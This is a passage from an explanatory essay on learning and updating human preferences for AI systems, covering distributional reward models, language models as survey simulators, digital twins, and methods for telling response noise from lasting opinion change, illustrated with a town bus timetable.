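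That proof assumes that people never make mistakes, but mistakes carry some information about how strongly people feel. If residents choose with Bradley–Terry noise and β = 1, those who would gain 1 pick the change about 73% of the time, and those who would lose 3 pick it 5% of the time. The change then narrowly loses with 46% of the vote, but it would get the same share if all residents were nearly indifferent. To tell these cases apart, the town would have to ask the same people to make the same choice several times. It could then invert the formula to recover 1 and −3 from the rates of 73% and 5%.

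Researchers have begun to study this kind of data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that average reward across types of user can't be learned from anonymous answers, and develops an approximate method that pairs each answer with another from the same person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) examines how many repeated answers a developer needs from each person, and notes that platforms may struggle to get them. This second paper treats β as known and the same for everyone, which would again undercount people who choose carelessly.

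### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a different output, which they call distributional preference learning. Instead of one score, the model predicts a range of scores that different people might give an option, along with how common each is. In one version the range is a bell curve, so the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option. In another it assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. The bell-curve version predicts that

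P(A over B) = Φ( (μ of A − μ of B) / √(σ² of A + σ² of B) )

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. Suppose A's mean is 0.5 above B's. If the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.4, the square root is 0.5, the ratio is 1, and A wins 84% of comparisons. If they are 3 and 4, the ratio is 0.1 and A wins only 54%. An option that divides people therefore produces closer results against all its rivals than its mean would suggest, and training increases its standard deviation to account for this.

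The researchers tested the method on a public dataset in which people had picked the more helpful chatbot answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They trained the model without labels for the two halves, then measured how much of the variation in its predicted scores came from differences between the answers, with the rest due to hidden context. In the bell-curve version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for the two together. The researchers could tell from the drop that the combined data contained a disagreement, even without the labels.

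The predicted spread also allows a cautious decision rule, which ranks options by a low percentile of their scores instead of the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this rule on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Such an answer often looks both helpful and harmful, so its scores spread widely. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data ranked the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts. The version with a fixed list of scores did so for 32.1% when they used its mean, but for only 13.4% when they used the first percentile. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness on harmless prompts stayed at 66.2%. Predicting a spread therefore helped only when combined with the cautious rule.

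If the town ranked timetables by the tenth percentile, it would reject the late bus, because the tenth percentile is −3 for the change and 0 for keeping the current timetable. But under this rule the town would accept a change in which 9% of residents lost 3 each, and could reject one that greatly benefited 89% because the other 11% lost 0.1. Choosing the percentile is partly a decision about whose losses count, which a later section covers.

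Comparisons also leave the size of the spread uncertain. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that if every mean and every standard deviation were ten times larger, the formula would predict exactly the same choices. This doesn't affect how a cautious rule ranks the options, but the town can't tell whether the disagreement is about serious losses or minor ones. The paper proposes adding two anchors, questions about whether an option is better than a fixed standard. Suppose 69% of residents call a timetable at least acceptable, which the town defines as a score of 0, and 31% call it good, defined as a score of 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, the mean is half a standard deviation above 0 and half a standard deviation below 1, so the mean must be 0.5 and the standard deviation 1.

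Even a correctly measured spread in preferences may not reflect differences between people. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) notes that when people must pick one of two options, a split result can reflect lasting differences, indifference that the forced choice hides, or both. Suppose three timetables each tie 50–50 with the others. Half the town may rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, or everyone may be choosing at random. If each resident ranked all three, the divided town would produce only two of the six possible orders, while random choice would produce all six about equally often. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for using preferences over three options for a similar reason.

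### Language models as pollsters

The methods described so far need comparisons from the people concerned. Language models have been trained on a great deal of what people have written about their opinions, so a developer can instead describe a population to a model, give it a survey question, and have it estimate what percentage would choose each answer. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim et al., 2026) measures the accuracy of these estimates as an equivalent number of survey respondents. A simulator, meaning a language model used in this way, is worth r respondents if its predictions are on average as accurate as a survey of r randomly chosen people.

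The calculation starts with how much a single random answer varies. If a share θ of people choose each option, the variance V is the sum of θ × (1 − θ) over the options. For a 60–40 split that is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. A survey of n people has an expected squared error of V/n. The simulator's own squared error, G, is the sum of its squared misses on each option, averaged over many questions. Setting the two errors equal gives

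r = V / G

If a simulator misses a 60–40 split by ten percentage points, it is off by 0.1 on both options, so G is 0.02 and r is 0.48/0.02, or 24. A simulator as accurate as a sample of about two dozen people therefore makes errors of around ten points on questions like this one.

We can use the same unit to measure the value of the town's survey as it ages. In the earlier example, 69% chose the late bus in the first year, but 45% would in the tenth. By then the old figure is off by 24 points, so G is about 0.115 and V is about 0.495. A survey of 1,000 people is therefore worth about four respondents on that question.

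A weighted average can combine simulated and real answers, counting the simulator as r extra people. Bang and colleagues prove that if a simulator is as accurate as r real respondents and independent of the real sample, combining it with n real respondents gives an estimate as accurate as n + r respondents would. They checked this by estimating the weights for a combination of simulators on six survey programmes and testing the result on a seventh. With the simulators added, five real respondents gave an estimate as accurate as 29 would alone, and 100 gave one as accurate as 123. A rough guess at r is good enough, since any weight up to twice the correct one still beats ignoring the simulator. But a survey of 1,000 people would gain almost nothing from the equivalent of 23 more.

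Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models from six developers on 1,211 survey questions. Of these, 961 were older questions from seven large survey programmes, and the models may have seen some of the answers in training. The other 250 came from polls that nine pollsters ran in October and early November 2026, after every model's training had ended.

| What the estimate is for | Source | Worth in respondents |
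|---|---|---|
| Whole populations, 961 older questions | Assuming that all answers are equally common | 4 |
| | Another population's real answer to the same question | 10 |
| | One simulator | 6 to 23 |
| | All sixteen simulators together | 25 |
| Whole populations, 250 new questions | One simulator | 7 to 49 |
| | All sixteen simulators together | 50 |
| Groups within a population, 246 new questions | The overall result, applied to every group | 15 |
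| | Best simulator alone | 27 |
| | Best simulator, given the overall result | 163 |
| Whole populations, 44 repeated questions | Best simulator alone | 86 |
| | The previous poll | 286 |

The models did better on the new questions than on the old ones, so memory of published results can't explain their overall performance. Bang and colleagues attribute the difference to geography, since the new polls came mostly from the United States and Western Europe. But memory probably explains why the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 345 respondents on the General Social Survey, a long-running and much-cited American survey, compared with 13 to 79 on the other six programmes.

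Even the best model was only as accurate as a survey of 13 to 17 respondents on three sets of questions that cover Africa, Latin America and other populations with less presence online. A tenth of the questions accounted for half of Claude Fable 5.2's squared error, and users can't identify those questions from its average accuracy. Interviewing more people reduces the error on any question, but repeating a query to a simulator does not.

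Averaging several models does little to cancel such errors, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. On the older questions, the sixteen models together had a worth of 25, compared with 23 for the best model alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, their worths would have added up to 207. The two best models were almost three times closer to each other than to the real results. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) also found shared errors when comparing nine model configurations with polls from the 2024 US presidential election. All nine overestimated how favourably voters saw Kamala Harris, and access to internet search did not consistently help.

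So agreement between several AI systems would be weak evidence that the town's residents agree with them, because the systems seem to draw on much the same public record, which probably contains little about one town's buses.

### Real answers that correct a simulator

A simulator also tends to make similar errors on related questions, so a known error on one can be used to correct its predictions on others. Suppose it predicts that 50% of all residents and 70% of night workers want the late bus, but a survey finds that 60% of all residents want it. The simulator was ten points too low for the whole town, so it was probably too low for night workers too. Adding the predicted gap between the two groups to the survey result gives a corrected estimate for night workers of 60 + (70 − 50) = 80%.

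Bang and colleagues express this as a formula. Let ρ be the correlation between two errors of equal size. Averaging a second model with the first multiplies the prediction's worth by 2/(1 + ρ), while correcting the prediction with a real answer to a related question multiplies it by 1/(2(1 − ρ)). At ρ = 0.8, the second model increases the prediction's worth by 11%, while the real answer multiplies it by 2.5.

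They tested this on twenty groups in a weekly American poll, divided by characteristics such as age, party and race. With the arithmetic correction alone, Claude Fable 5.2's predictions were worth as much as answers from 116 members of a group, up from 27. Putting the overall result in the prompt and asking again raised this to 163, and combining that prediction with answers from 25 real members of the group raised it to 186. Before those 25 members were added, a statistical model that used the real survey data without a simulator was worth only 22, so most of the gain depended on the language model.

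This is the most promising result for the town, because a survey of 1,000 people measures the overall split well but might include only 20 night workers. But the correction needs a current overall result. If the town used its year-one figure in year ten, the 24-point error would carry over into the estimate for every group.

Other questions from the same survey help less, but still more than extra models do. On the weekly poll, Claude Fable 5.2 alone was worth 31 respondents. Adding twelve more models added 1.5, adding the real results of three other questions added 7, and adding the real results of half the survey's questions added 19. Recent answers from other pollsters, or from the same pollster a week earlier, made little difference. A town with limited interviews does better to spread them over all its questions. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, asking everyone every question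 and pooling the answers with the simulator was worth 81 respondents, while concentrating the interviews on half the questions and predicting the rest was worth 72.

When a question had been asked before, the earlier poll predicted the new result far better than any simulator. For 44 questions repeated after a median of 12 days, the earlier poll was worth 286 respondents, and pooling it with a simulator added at most 1%. When the earlier result was included in the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 390, but the other models showed no clear improvement. This advantage shrinks with time. When Bang and colleagues used General Social Survey results from 2016 and 2018 to predict those from 2021 and 2022, the old results were worth 75 respondents, and adding simulators raised that to between 85 and 171. The 2021 and 2022 results were published before the models' training ended, so some of the gain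 may come from memorisation.

All these figures concern opinions on public affairs. In a smaller test, Bang and colleagues had twelve models predict which of four chatbot answers people would prefer for each of 130 prompts. Each model was as informative as 5 to 14 human raters, and the twelve combined were as informative as 16. Predicting what people want from an AI system seems to be no easier than predicting their political opinions.

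### Training a model on surveys

Developers can also train a language model specifically to predict survey results. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, assembled a dataset called SubPOP, with 3,362 questions and about 70,000 records of how a particular group answered one of them. They trained four open models to match the percentages for each group. The penalty for a wrong prediction is the sum, over the answers, of

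real share × ln(real share / predicted share)

This penalizes a model heavily for underestimating a large minority. If the real split is 60–40, the penalty is 0.31 for predicting 90–10 and 0.02 for predicting 50–50.

Suh and colleagues tested the models by measuring how far along the answer scale the predicted responses would have to move to match the real ones. For the largest model, this distance fell from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094 after training. By comparison, it was 0.178 when all answers were assumed to be equally common and 0.031 for a fresh sample of real people. Across the four models, training reduced the distance by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternative. Training also improved predictions for another organization's survey, and it helped nearly as much for groups that weren't in the training data, such as particular age bands. They estimated that one of their models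 would need 25 times as much data to reach 0.07, which would still be more than twice the distance for real people. They left open whether such models can follow opinions that change over time.

Newer general models have caught up with this approach. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a small survey-trained model with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. On the kinds of survey it was trained on, the small model misplaced about 6.1% of answers, the same as the two Claude models. On new questions it misplaced 4.7%, compared with 3.7% for Opus 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. The town's timetable questions would be new, so the town would probably do better with a general model and its own survey results than with a model trained on national polls.

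Accuracy also depends on whether a developer asks the model for percentages directly or has it play one resident after another. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared the two methods on 84 policy questions and 20 demographic groups, using the older model GPT-4o-mini. Asking for percentages came closer to the real distribution in 77% of cases. The simulated individuals were much too alike, because the model kept giving the most typical answer for the group. Bang and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for simulated individuals with newer models.

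One system can predict individuals more accurately than another but predict the overall distribution less accurately. If 60% of residents want the late bus, a system that predicts "late bus" for everybody is correct for 60% of them, but its predicted distribution is 100–0 instead of 60–40. A system that assigns predictions at random in the right proportions matches the distribution exactly but is correct for only 52% of residents, since 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

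A measure of agreement that gives no credit for predicting the same answer for everyone can avoid this problem. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) used such a measure and still found a conflict between matching individuals and matching the overall distribution. Three models predicted two attitudes to vaccines for 340 Americans, with six versions of the prompt. Presenting each person's details as a formal survey record improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individuals about federal oversight of vaccine safety, but made its overall distribution less accurate. The agreement score rose because the predictions became more varied, even though their average squared error grew slightly. The other two models didn't show this trade-off.

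Results with the basic prompt were also poor. A standard statistical model using the same six facts about each person agreed more closely with individuals' answers in four of six comparisons. Among the real respondents, 4% disagreed that vaccines are safe, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 34% and GPT-5.4-mini predicted none. A town that tuned its prompt until the system predicted individual residents well would still have to check the predicted totals separately.

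### Simulating particular people

Demographic facts such as age and party do little to explain why two similar people disagree. In 2024, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* described an attempt to simulate 1,052 real individuals by giving a language model a transcript of an interview with each. The simulations predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The figure attracted a lot of attention, and companies began to sell such simulations, often called digital twins.

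*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is a retitled version of the study, redone with Claude Opus 5.5. It compares how much each kind of information improved predictions. Choosing the most common answer for everybody was right 59.3% of the time. Demographic facts raised accuracy only to 60.4%, while a two-hour interview raised it to 69.4%, and the interview plus a survey to 72.8%. The participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, and this inconsistency, which the next section covers, limits how accurate any prediction can be. Removing 80% of each interview transcript lowered accuracy by only about two points, so the interviews needn't be so long.

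The simulations were much less successful at predicting what people did with money. In five economic games with real payments, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, no version predicted choices more accurately than assuming everyone would make the average choice. The simulated players' choices were closer than real people's to the ones that would earn the most. This matters for the bus system, which has to predict what residents would do and how much it would matter to them, as well as what they would say in a survey.

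In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test, using GPT-4.1 to create a twin of each person from their earlier answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, finances and thinking. They then recruited the same people for 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 with demographic facts alone and 0.734 with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629, so even a high score can reflect very little knowledge of an individual.

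The full set of answers did help the twins tell people apart. The average correlation between twins and their humans was 0.20, compared with 0.145 with demographic facts alone. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who rate something 2 and 4 out of 7. If both twins answer 3, each is off by one point. If they answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but their answers also show which person gave the higher rating. A town could use twins like these to guess who would miss a bus route most, but not whether any particular resident would miss it enough to object.

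The twins' answers varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of purely demographic twins than to those of the people they represented. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Their answers also showed more trust in other people, more comfort with technology and more knowledge than those of the people they represented. Changing the underlying model, including to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help much.

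Part of the difference between the two studies comes from how close the questions were to the information the model had about each person. Park and colleagues removed questions that duplicated the interview, but the transcripts still stated the answer to about one scored question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Many of the questions in Peng and colleagues' studies were entirely new. The choice of model may matter too. With Claude Opus 5.5, the simulations in the Park study matched their own person's answers 73% of the time and those of a generic simulation, given no personal information, 64% of the time. Peng and colleagues had found the reverse, with simulations closer to the generic one than to the person. But the same model, given the same rich interviews, failed on the economic games, so a better model doesn't seem to be enough.

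Other studies of digital twins also warn about how to read average accuracy. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in personality questionnaires as a given person would, and found that many predictions with a low average error stayed close to how people score in general. The twins Peng and colleagues used had earlier reached 71.7% accuracy, or 87.7% of people's own consistency, but *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that this accuracy doesn't show how many real interviews a researcher could skip.

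### What a correct percentage leaves out

Bang and colleagues score only marginal shares, the percentage of people who give each answer to one question taken by itself. A simulator could score perfectly and still not give the town information it needs. For example, it could correctly predict a 60–40 vote for the late bus without showing whether the 40% stood to lose 3 or 0.1.

Marginal shares also don't show whether the same people lose each time. Suppose a survey shows that 40% of residents would be worse off with the late bus, and that 40% would be worse off if the town moved the stop by the market. If they are the same people, 40% of residents lose twice and 60% lose nothing. If the two groups don't overlap, 80% lose once and 20% lose nothing.

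To find out which is true, the town would need each resident's answers to both questions, and simulated answers are an unreliable substitute. Park and colleagues measured the correlation between people's answers to different questions. It averaged 0.12 among the real participants, 0.36 among simulations based on demographic facts, and 0.21 among those based on interviews and surveys. Simulated opinions also followed political ideology more closely than real ones did. A system that relied on such simulations would probably overestimate the overlap between the residents who lose from one change and those who lose from another.

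## Telling lasting change from noisy answers

So far each resident has had one set of preferences for the system to learn. But real people often give different answers to the same question because they misread it, get tired, or notice a different detail the second time. This is response noise, variation in a person's answers that reflects no lasting change in what they want. Drift is lasting change in preferences, in one person or in a population. A system that acts for ten years has to tell the two apart, but both first appear as a changed answer.

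Suppose a resident consistently prefers the late bus but ticks the wrong box 15% of the time. Two of this resident's answers disagree if exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255

So even with no drift, the resident contradicts an earlier answer in 25.5% of repeats. If 1,000 equally careless residents fill in the survey twice, about 255 will seem to have changed their minds.

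The total hardly changes between surveys, because errors in the two directions balance. If 60% of residents prefer the late bus and people err 15% of the time, both surveys should show 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 15 = 57%. But a change in carelessness can look like drift. If people rush the second survey and err 25% of the time, the result falls to 55% even though nobody's preference has changed.

Noise also affects how to judge a prediction. The participants in Park and colleagues' study, discussed in the previous section, repeated their own answers only 79.5% of the time, but a prediction can be more accurate than that. A system that knew every resident's real preference would match 85% of their answers, while their own earlier answers would match only 74.5%, because either the earlier or the later answer could be wrong. A system that predicts people better than they repeat themselves may just be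 averaging out their mistakes.

### How answers vary within days

*Moral Change or Noise?*, a study introduced in the first section, measured how often people contradict themselves on a serious question. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They saw eight facts about each patient, including dependent children, years on the waiting list, years of life gained and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 such pairs. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the position of the patients shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 of those completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average.

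Participants departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Somebody who departs 20% of the time would contradict themselves in 32% of repeats, by the same arithmetic as before. As the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, departures were more common when some facts favored one patient and some the other, when a participant's other answers implied that the two patients were nearly equal, and among participants who weighed many facts. A changed answer is therefore better evidence of a real change when the question is easy than when it is hard.

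The researchers then looked for changes in how each participant decided. They fitted a simple model to each person's 60 answers in a session, with a weight for each of the eight facts. They then checked how often the same person's models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 new pairs, after allowing for chance. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew. They split the participants into four groups at the median on both measures.

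| Repeated answers | Fitted model | Participants | What changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | They relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them |
| Steady | Shifting | 49 | The same, but they began by weighing more facts |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Very little; they kept weighing many facts |
| Unsteady | Shifting | 153 | They kept weighing many facts, with large changes in the weights |

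A median split labels half the participants unsteady however steady people are in general, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is. The two measures also overlap, because 60 error-prone answers give somewhat different weights each time, even if the person hasn't changed. The evidence of growing change in the last group is weaker than it looks, since the measure adds up shifts between sessions and so can only increase. The researchers accept that this group may have been answering partly at random.

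Less stable participants were much harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate neural network for each participant, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. With a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was only 5 points. The language model made more errors than the separate networks in all four groups, and the gap narrowed because the increase in errors was larger for stable participants than for unstable ones.

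A high error rate could come entirely from noise. But noise adds about the same error whenever a developer tests the model, while drift adds more the longer the developer waits. The growing error described in the first section, which came from the least stable group, therefore suggests drift. Error also grew somewhat in the most stable group, for models trained on any of the first three sessions. So constant noise can't explain all of the error, although boredom that built up over the sessions might have had the same effect as drift.

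The records of choices don't show why people changed. Participants who came to rely on fewer facts may have been tired and taken a shortcut, in which case a developer should trust their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what they thought by making the choices, in which case the later answers are better. *Moral Change or Noise?* calls this a fundamental limit of learning from choices and recommends collecting people's reasons as well. The developer again needs a normative assumption to decide which answers to trust.

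The reasons people give for their choices can also be unreliable. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them. Those with the steadiest answers gave ratings that differed most from the weights implied by their choices, and they named more facts than they seemed to use. The difference between groups was barely statistically significant.

The study was also short. Participants who completed five sessions took a little over eight days on average, so the results give the town some idea of how noisy its survey is, but little idea of how preferences will change over ten years.

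### Settled dispositions and active updating

For longer periods, researchers use panel surveys, which put the same questions to the same people every year or two. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used them to compare two models of how a person's answers develop. In the active updating model, people start from their previous answer and adjust it for whatever has influenced them since:

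answer now = previous answer + new influences

The adjusted answer becomes the starting point for the next one, so changes last. In the settled dispositions model, people have a fixed baseline that they acquired before the study began, and each answer departs from it only temporarily:

answer now = baseline + temporary influences

Two surveys can't separate the models, because people's answers change under both. A third survey can. Suppose a resident rates the late bus 2 out of 10 in one survey and 8 in the next. Under active updating, the best guess for the third rating is 8, and the old 2 is irrelevant. Under settled dispositions, both ratings are equally good clues to the baseline, so the best guess is their average, 5. Kiley and Vaisey fitted a formula that allows for anything in between:

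third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here β measures how predictable the answers are, and φ is the share of weight given to the more recent answer. A φ of 0.5 indicates settled dispositions, while values closer to 1 indicate updating.

They applied it to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, using three panels of American adults between 2006 and 2014. Each panel answered three times over four years. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of the questions, and φ was between 0.5 and 0.6 for most questions.

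Of 2,259 people who said in three surveys whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, 257 changed their answer between the first two. If nobody had really changed their mind, about half of the 257 should have kept the new answer in the third survey, because a person whose underlying opinion is fixed is exactly as likely to answer "no, yes, yes" as "yes, no, yes". Instead, 147 kept it and 110 went back. Kiley and Vaisey count the 18 people above the halfway mark as evidence of lasting change. A better count is 37, the difference between 147 and 110, since temporary changes should produce as many people who keep the new answer as people who go back. That is under 2% of the sample. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, lasting change involved less than 1% of people on most questions and never more than 5%. The corrected count doubles these limits to 2% and 10%, so lasting change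 is still uncommon.

Nobody can tell which 37 of the 147 they were. *Nobody (really) changes*, a post about the same research, explains that with three surveys both models can produce individuals who look as if they changed permanently. A town could use this method to estimate how many residents had changed, but not to decide whose predicted preferences to update.

A follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 sets of data from the same 183 questions. It fitted the competing models to all three answers instead of predicting only the third. If answers two years apart have a correlation of 0.8, the settled-dispositions model predicts the same correlation over four years, while a simple updating model predicts 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because some of the resemblance is lost at each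 step. The settled model fitted better in 71% of cases and the updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.

Updating fitted better in all three panels for only three questions: reading a newspaper, going to bars, and having a gun at home. Gun ownership is a useful check on the method, since a gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it. Changes in habits were generally more lasting than changes in opinions. Updating fitted better in 41% of cases for social behaviour and 50% for religious behaviour such as attending church, probably because other people help to keep a new habit going. Catching a particular bus is more like these habits than like an opinion on abortion, so the town should expect more lasting change than the panels showed overall.

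Kiley and Vaisey also found consistent age differences on 22 of the 108 questions that showed any updating, and on most of these, people aged 30 or under updated more. Opinions on gay rights were an exception to the general stability. All six questions on the subject showed updating, during years when leading politicians were changing their positions and the issue was constantly in the news.

Some apparent updating came from changes in what a question referred to. Confidence in the leadership of the executive branch had a φ of 0.95 in the panel that spanned a change of president, but 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely within Barack Obama's presidency. After the change, people were judging a different administration, perhaps by the same standards. The town will face this problem whenever the service changes. If the late bus becomes unreliable and residents stop choosing it, a system that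 doesn't record punctuality will count this as a loss of interest in traveling at night.

The method has a serious weakness for the town's purposes, because it cannot detect a change that all residents share. If they all moved the same distance towards the midday service, the constant in the formula would absorb the shift, φ would stay at 0.5, and the test would wrongly indicate settled dispositions. Errors in the answers also move φ towards 0.5, and so do people who make lasting changes in opposite directions between surveys. Vaisey and Kiley found that a model with fixed baselines and no movement in the average answer fitted 83% of their data sets acceptably, which partly answers the worry about a shared shift. But this covers only four years, and a small shift each year could matter to a timetable after ten.

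### What longer panels add

Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, objected that studies spanning a few years would miss lasting changes, and analysed 428 measures from six long panels in five countries, in which some people had answered for decades. One model gave each person a straight line with its own starting level and slope, so that people could change gradually in different directions. It fitted best for 297 of the measures, and a model of settled dispositions fitted best for 112. Kiley and Vaisey's version of active updating fitted best for none.

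The two sides' measurements are fairly close, although their conclusions sound opposed. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues estimate that the average change in Lersch's data was about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. If answers follow a bell curve, two people picked at random differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, so the change over ten years was roughly a sixteenth of that gap. Both sides had been counting the questions on which they could detect any change, and with a large enough sample, researchers can detect even a very small one.

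Edelmann and colleagues therefore measured the amount of change. They applied Lersch's straight-line model to 609 questions from seven panels and divided the variation in people's answers into three parts: stable differences between people, lasting change within people, and fluctuation around each person's line. Their main measure leaves out the fluctuation:

ω = lasting change / (lasting change + stable differences)

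If stable differences account for 60% of the variation, lasting change for 6% and fluctuation for 34%, ω is 6/(60 + 6), or about 9%. The median ω over all questions was 9.4%, and the highest was 26%. On average, fluctuation accounted for more than four times as much variation as lasting change. So when a resident's answer changes, noise is usually a more likely explanation than lasting change, even in surveys that run for many years.

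The figure for fluctuation includes some real change. If somebody wants the late bus for five years while working nights and then goes back to their earlier preference, much of that change counts as noise when a straight line is fitted to their answers. ω is also no guide to whether a few people changed a lot or many changed a little. It tended to rise when the researchers followed the same question for longer, so the four-year American panels probably understate ω over ten years.

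*Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) tested whether people's political views change around six major life events: marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. The study used 40 measures of political views from four long panels in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It compared how people's views changed after an event with how the views of similar people who didn't experience it changed over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that happened to everybody.

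The median effect was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 43 of the 240 estimates were statistically distinguishable from zero. The main exceptions involved starting work, which moved some opinions on immigration by 0.08 to 0.10 and reduced trust in other people.

These results are less reassuring for planning a bus timetable than for forecasting politics. Someone who retires may keep the same view of immigration but no longer have a reason to catch the 8.05 bus. Their wish to get where they're going without a long wait may be as settled as any political opinion, but the journeys they make change. A system that knew when residents retired or changed shifts could follow many changes in their bus preferences without a new survey, but it would be unlikely to predict changes in their politics that way.

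### When the residents change instead of their minds

A town's preferences can drift even if every resident's stay fixed. This is cohort replacement, a change in a population's views because people with other views enter and leave it. The term comes from generations, as older people die and younger ones take their place, but the arithmetic is the same when people move house. Suppose 2% of the town's residents leave each year and the same number arrive. Of the leavers 40% support night buses, and of the newcomers 70%. Each year support rises by

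0.02 × (70 − 40) = 0.6 percentage points

After ten years that comes to 6 points, enough to turn 46% support into a majority of 52%, though nobody has changed their mind.

The same calculation gives the largest change that turnover alone could cause. In the first section's example, the share choosing the late bus falls by 24 points over ten years. At 2% a year, turnover could account for at most 20 of those points, and only if everyone who left wanted the late bus and no newcomer did. So some of the residents who stayed must have changed their answers.

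Cohort replacement can account for a large part of real shifts in opinion. Americans became more favourable to both gay marriage and legal marijuana in the years that Kiley and Vaisey studied. Their results suggest that many individuals changed their minds about gay marriage, but that opinion on marijuana moved mainly because the population changed. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024) compared 56 questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020 and found that replacement seems to play a larger part on sensitive subjects. If people change their minds through conversation, replacement might matter less for a subject as easy to discuss as buses.

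Replacement and changes of mind can also hide each other. *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* describes a way to divide a shift in the total into the parts due to changing group sizes, changes within groups, and the combination of the two. Suppose night workers grow from 20% to 30% of the town while their support for the late bus falls from 90% to 80%. Everyone else stays at 50%. Total support rises only from 58% to 59%. The larger number of night workers adds 4 points, and their falling support takes away 2. The combination takes away 1 more, because the fall also applies to the extra night workers.

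The choice of survey determines which of these changes a town can detect. Surveying the original 1,000 respondents again would show the night workers changing their minds but would miss the newcomers. A fresh random sample each time would include the newcomers but couldn't show whether any individual had changed their mind.

### Building a model that can tell them apart

To separate noise from drift, the town first needs to know how noisy its survey is. It can find out by giving some respondents the same questions again a few weeks later, when few of them will have changed their minds. If 25.5% of the answers differ, the error rate is 15%, as in the earlier calculation. Suppose the town surveys the same people in year ten and 40% of their answers differ from the first ones. If a share c of them have really switched sides, then

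0.40 = 0.745 × c + 0.255 × (1 − c)

because two answers from somebody who has switched will disagree 74.5% of the time. The solution is c = 0.30, so 30% of these people have changed their minds, although 40% changed their answers. Without the early repeat, the town couldn't make this correction.

A system that keeps learning also has to decide how much weight to give each new piece of evidence. In the first section's formula for the gap caused by drift, this weight was the learning rate, and the AI assistant saw people's values exactly. If it sees noisy answers instead, a high learning rate makes it chase the noise. For errors that are independent of each other, the typical error from noise is

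noise in one answer × √(learning rate / (2 − learning rate))

The table is based on the same drift as before, 0.002 per step, and on the assumption that each answer typically misses the person's true value by 0.3. The last column combines the two errors by adding their squares and taking the square root.

| Learning rate | Error from lagging behind drift | Error from noise | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
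| 0.01 | 0.200 | 0.021 | 0.201 |
| 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.063 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.173 | 0.173 |

Of these four rates, 0.05 works best for one person. For the average of 1,000 people, the noise is about 32 times smaller, and a rate of 0.5 gives the lowest combined error, under 0.01. So the system should revise its estimate of the town quickly and its estimate of any one resident slowly. If it used a single rate for both, it would either follow individuals' slips or miss changes in the town.

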